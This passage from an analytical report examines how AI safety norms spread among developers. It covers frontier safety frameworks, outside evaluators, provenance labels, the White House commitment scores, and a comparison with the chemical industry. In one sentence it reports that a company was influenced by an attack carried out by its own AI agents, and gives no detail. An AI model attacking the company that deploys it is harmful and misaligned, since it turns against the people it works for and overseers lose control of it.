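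The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November 2026, the day before it began selling shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signed statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

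The signatories agree on little else. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers and open-source advocates alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. Some signatories would benefit commercially from a weaker Anthropic, though this hardly applies to the mathematicians and philosophers on the list.

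The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, of dropping in February its promise to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The charge about the promise is plainly correct. The charge about investors is the most damaging, because people who pay as much as Anthropic's investors did expect the company to keep growing quickly. Its share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

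Anthropic's fullest defence is in Amodei's second essay, which appeared twelve days later and relies on the race to the top. Amodei admits to many mistakes but writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He mainly objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example draws its rivals into competing on capabilities as well as safety. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, rivals that copy them will be somewhat safer but will reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

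The six-week delay answers part of the criticism, because Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after new shareholders bought into the fast-growing company. The delay will be easier to judge in January 2027, when Anthropic must decide whether its security is good enough to begin training.

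## The cases compared and the theories tested

Companies rarely publish what a safety practice costs them, so the costs given for the seven norms are estimates. The uptake column gives the highest level that any dominant developer reached, even where others did much less.

| Norm | Originator | Cost to a large adopter | Main outside pressure | Highest uptake | Did it last? | Did law follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
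| Consent before copying a voice or face | Descript, Synthesia and other startups | Low for studio voices, higher for mass-market products | Actors, estates and the threat of lawsuits | Kept when costly, for a time (OpenAI) | Yes, with serious lapses | In part: laws punish some copying but don't require consent checks |
| Codes for synthetic media and child safety | Partnership on AI; Thorn and All Tech Is Human | Low | Criminal law and the White House | Practised, by the companies' own accounts | Yes, with less reporting | In part: abuse material was already illegal |
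| Provenance labels | WITNESS, Truepic and Adobe's coalition | Low for AI tools, moderate for platforms | Expected law | Practised (Google, OpenAI) | Yes, and it improved | Yes, in the EU and some US states |
| Licences that ban harmful uses | RAIL Initiative and BigScience | Low until rivals offered simpler terms | Little | Written into policy (Meta, Google) | At Meta, but not for Google's newest models | No |
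| Frontier safety frameworks | METR and Anthropic | Low to write, very high if they force a pause | Government summits | Practised (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Yes, but Anthropic removed its promise to pause | Yes, in California, New York and the EU |
| Outside evaluators | ARC Evals, now METR | Moderate: staff time, secrets and awkward findings | Security incidents | Practised (Anthropic) | Yes, and access deepened | In part: California requires disclosure only |
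| Withholding, stopping or slowing | OpenAI, when it was small | High | Security incidents | Kept when costly (OpenAI) | Lapsed after ChatGPT, revived in 2026 | No |

Both entries at the top level are OpenAI's. A norm that costs a company nothing can't reach that level, because nobody can see whether the company would keep it at a loss. Cost also doesn't predict which norms lasted. Google dropped its licence bans, although they cost it almost nothing, while OpenAI paused training at much greater expense.

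### No clear tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle predicts slow adoption at first, then rapid adoption once enough members, or the critical ones, have joined. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which reviews research on how norms change, cites experimental support for this idea. In some cases, the whole group might adopt a different convention once the minority keeping to it passed a certain size.

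Two of the seven norms spread in roughly this way. After three companies published safety frameworks, sixteen promised at a single summit to publish them. Four large developers joined the committee behind Content Credentials in 2024.

However, a government deadline can produce the same rush of adoptions as a tipping point. The companies that held out help distinguish the two, because in a cascade they should adopt the norm to conform. But six Seoul signatories still had no framework long after the deadline, and xAI did not copy its rivals' refusal to sexualise photographs of real people. With only about six leading developers, two or three decisions in the same season can also look like a cascade by chance. The evidence does not show a tipping point for any of the seven norms.

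The idea of a critical member fits the cases better, though such a member can also end a norm by abandoning it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, its departure alone was enough to end a restraint that several companies had shared. McKeown's stage of norm regress also fits this case, along with Google's licences and Anthropic's deleted promise to pause.

The life cycle also predicts that norms against bodily harm to innocent people will spread furthest. Companies agreed quickly on child safety, but the conduct this norm prohibits was already illegal. Safety frameworks are a counterexample. They address catastrophes that have not happened and whose causes experts dispute, yet twelve companies published one and legislators in two US states made them compulsory. A likely reason is that each company could set its own thresholds, which made the norm easy to accept.

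### Ambition and reach

Hockerts and Wüstenhagen expect large followers to adopt a weaker norm than the pioneers and spread it to more people. The weaker terms appear in three cases. The Partnership on AI's code required less of toolmakers on consent than Synthesia already required of itself, Meta and Google adopted softer versions of several bans in the BLOOM licence, and OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

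Other cases contradict the prediction. Microsoft checked consent more strictly than most of the voice-cloning startups that Consumer Reports tested. The frontier safety frameworks of the startups Magic and Cohere ranked near the bottom. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason is the lighter pressure on developers of weaker models, which would apply to a large company like Amazon as well as to startups.

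The theory's definition of a pioneer explains some of these exceptions. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen define a "David" as small, new and at least as interested in social or environmental aims as in money. METR and the RAIL volunteers fit that description much better than a startup that sells voice clones to anyone who ticks a box. The theory therefore does not imply that small companies in general will be stricter. But if a researcher calls a startup a David only after seeing how strict it is, the prediction becomes true by definition. To avoid this, researchers need to establish the startup's aims from other evidence, such as its ownership or founding documents.

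The prediction about reach also needs a qualification, because large companies extend a norm's reach only as far as they practise it. A supermarket that stocks organic food puts it in front of millions of shoppers. Meta has billions of users, but Instagram seldom showed labels in Indicator's tests, so most of those users gained little from Meta's support for labels.

### Compulsion, imitation and shared staff

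Compulsion explains when large companies acted on labels and frameworks better than DiMaggio and Powell's other two processes do, since both labels and frameworks followed government deadlines. It explains little about licences, which no government demanded, or about the pauses and embedded evaluators of 2026, which followed security incidents and preceded the White House Accord.

Imitation is easier to see in the wording of rules than in their timing. Google's terms for Gemma repeat definitions from the BLOOM licence, and Google's consent sentence for custom voices matches OpenAI's. Only the Gemma terms suggest that a large company copied a small organisation's text. OpenAI and Google were peers when they adopted the same consent sentence, which fits the theory that companies prefer to copy their peers.

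Shared staff and professional ties matter most for frameworks and outside testing. Staff at rival laboratories wrote about such tests together before any framework existed. But staff can only bring companies the standards their profession already has. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample was very small and had only one coder, but it suggests that independent checking is not yet routine even among the researchers who would be expected to bring it to companies.

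These processes often worked together. A deadline or an incident determined when companies needed a rule, and they then used one that somebody had already written. Small organisations therefore had more influence on what the rules contained than on when large companies adopted them.

Bloomfield's prediction that powerful companies will defend the old norm is harder to check, because delay and private lobbying leave few records. OpenAI and YouTube supported the NO FAKES bill, which posed little risk to general-purpose products, and Meta refused the European code for general-purpose models. Both cases are consistent with self-interest, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

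### A race in both directions

In Amodei's theory of a race to the top, competition between companies raises standards. Altman's promise to match Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators is the clearest example. But competition had the opposite effect on licences and on Google's restraint with chatbots. It also explains why several companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks that apply if a rival is careless.

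Research on competition supports the pessimistic view more often. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI laboratories write their own commitments, choose how to judge them and revise them alone, while rivals can undercut whoever spends more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition is "driving a race to the bottom" and proposes compulsory insurance so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions. Navaie sees a coordination problem when one laboratory adopts a strict norm alone, because the first adopter is at a disadvantage, and looks to institutions to solve it.

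*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified technological race. Unsafe choices became attractive to participants who had fallen behind and wanted to catch up, even when they bore a substantial risk themselves. A separate measure of each person's taste for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers controlled for the person's position and the earlier moves. Some participants made their safety conditional on what their opponents did, so both careful and careless behaviour could spread between players. These analyses were exploratory, and the players, unlike AI firms, had no investors or regulators.

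Google's hurry to release Bard fits the experiment well. Anthropic's training delay also fits, because a company that is ahead can more easily wait. OpenAI's pauses fit less well, since at least one critic thought by then that Anthropic was ahead of it. An attack by a company's own agents seems to have influenced it more than its place in the race did.

Safety practices can also improve without slowing anyone down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that would all lose from a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In the model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still chooses its own effort on capabilities and gains as much as before from speed. The accord's audits can still lower the risk by increasing effort on safety. If the model is right, a race to the top in testing could continue while laboratories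 compete as hard as before to build more capable systems.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

The best comparison across companies concerns the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in three rounds. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models with outside experts, share information about risks, protect model weights and mark AI-generated audio and images.

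Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a company that did the work without describing it got no credit.

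The average score was 53 per cent. The companies scored as follows, grouped by their size and age when they signed:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Technology giants, July 2023 | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% |
| Younger developers, July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Inflection 37% |
| Established companies, September 2023 | IBM 53%, NVIDIA 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 37% or 47%, Adobe 37% |
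| Startups, September 2023 | Cohere 43%, Scale AI 37% or 40%, Stability AI 37% |
| Apple, July 2024 | 13% |

The paper gives two different scores each for Palantir and Scale AI, but neither discrepancy changes the pattern. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better.

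Company size at the time of signing predicts the scores poorly, even though the July group included four very large companies. Anthropic and Inflection, both described as startups in O'Brien and Miller's report on the announcement, scored 43 percentage points apart. IBM and NVIDIA were far larger than Anthropic and scored far lower. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

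Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, distinguishes high scorers from low scorers more clearly. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The Forum has published guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments, and its members' models attract more scrutiny. Most members also gained a point directly from membership, because one indicator was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information on risks.

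Adobe led on provenance labelling, but it published little evidence on most of the other commitments and scored low. A company that originates one safety norm may pay little attention to the rest.

The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. The average was 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results, because Palantir's score was inconsistent. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but other companies had managed to describe their precautions. The companies scored 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

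Provenance had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half the companies got the four points despite making no audio or image models. That added 13 percentage points to the total of a company with nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent. Meta received full marks, although later audits found that Instagram left most synthetic images unlabelled. The indicators covered how a company marked its own output and its work on standards, so Meta could earn every point without showing its users a label.

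The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps that their other conduct contradicted. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with Thorn and another child protection organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of documented effort. They can't measure how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored the same companies before they signed.

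### Paper and practice

The theory of decoupling predicts that policies will spread faster than the work they describe, and most of the cases fit, Grok most clearly. The theory also predicts resistance to inspection, but the cases are less consistent on this point. The White House scores on outside reporting fit the prediction, while METR's access to Anthropic is a partial exception.

Outsiders can't easily measure whether signing a commitment makes an AI company safer. There is better data on the chemical industry. After the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. Nash's chapter on trade association codes finds that such codes appeared only in industries that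 the public and government distrusted, so outside pressure came first there too.

Responsible Care specified management practices for companies to adopt but set no pollution targets. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from a federal register of toxic releases and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same industry, so that a small paint factory would not look cleaner than a large one merely because it made less paint.

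Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had more reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave such companies some protection, since a company in trouble could point to the code and look like the other signatories.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about calling the programme harmful. This test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 progress sped up among non-members rather than members. King and Lenox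 thought the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

A simple count of falling emissions at member companies would have made Responsible Care look like a success. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still presents its results in a similar way. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 39 per cent fall in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions since 2017, but the figures cover only members. One change is that third parties now audit nearly 1,200 member facilities. AI companies' totals of blocked requests have the same weakness, because they include no comparison with companies that didn't sign.

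The chemical study also gives a reason to doubt that signing shows care. xAI signed the White House Accord eight months after the Grok scandal, and a company with a damaged reputation may have the most to gain from signing. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety body, which another scholar judged highly successful. A government regulator backed that body and could punish a plant that ignored it. Frontier safety frameworks moved closer to the nuclear model when California made companies liable for violating their own frameworks.

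Following a policy faithfully may not be enough either. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to its seals on earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. An AI company could similarly treat each release without a catastrophe as proof that its tests are good enough. Such a company would still count as "practised" on the scale of uptake, because it would be doing what it promised.

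### Model cards spread from Google

Norms also pass from large companies to small ones. In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Hugging Face, then much smaller than Google, formally adopted the format. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), Hugging Face provided training materials and displayed each model's description file on its page under the label "Model Card". A developer who uploaded a model with a description therefore followed the convention in name, perhaps without having heard of Google's paper.

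The evidence of influence is better here than in most of the seven cases. Google's researchers published first, and Hugging Face uses the same name for the same kind of document. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* credits the idea to Google. Mitchell later helped write Hugging Face's guide (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022), in *Model Card Guidebook*), so the norm's author brought it from one organisation to the other. Large AI companies have seldom credited a startup so openly. They may have borrowed less, or they may gain less from crediting a startup than a startup gains from crediting them.

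Even this case has no single originator. Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* explains that two earlier proposals for documenting data, data statements and datasheets, inspired model cards. If a norm this well documented has several sources, the word "originator" probably simplifies the other cases too.

Many developers adopted the card without much of its content. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60 per cent mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. Developers already know their model's architecture,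 but they have to work to find out where it fails. The parts of the norm that took the least work spread furthest, as they did among the White House signatories.

Developers may also benefit from writing a good card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The additions were moderately correlated with higher weekly downloads. A norm can spread without a campaign if it brings developers more users, but few of the seven norms could spread that way.

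### What the cases cannot settle

The seven norms are a biased sample of what small organisations have proposed. A pledge that a large company copied leaves behind news reports, policies and sometimes a law, while a pledge that everyone ignored may disappear with the startup's website. If a hundred startups had each proposed a rule in 2019 and five rules had spread, a search today would probably find those five and a few of the others. The cases can therefore show how a norm spreads, but any success rate calculated from them would be too high.

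Accounts of influence are also biased. METR and Anthropic both take credit for frontier frameworks, for example, but few people at the companies that supposedly followed them have confirmed it, and those companies have reasons not to. Internal drafts and emails would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

A single shock can prompt several companies to act at once, making them appear to copy each other. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came before OpenAI's first pause, Amodei's pledge and the White House Accord. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures and notes that the one-page document was deliberately light-touch. Anthropic and OpenAI might each have invited evaluators that autumn even if the other had done nothing.

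The cases also overlap. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic appear in most of them, so one company's culture, or one chief executive's change of mind, can affect several cases. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members across some 1,500 chemical companies, but no similar comparison is possible in AI because there are only about six leading developers and they watch one another closely. A dated public register of safety pledges, including those from startups that later failed, would at least let researchers count the norms that nobody adopted.
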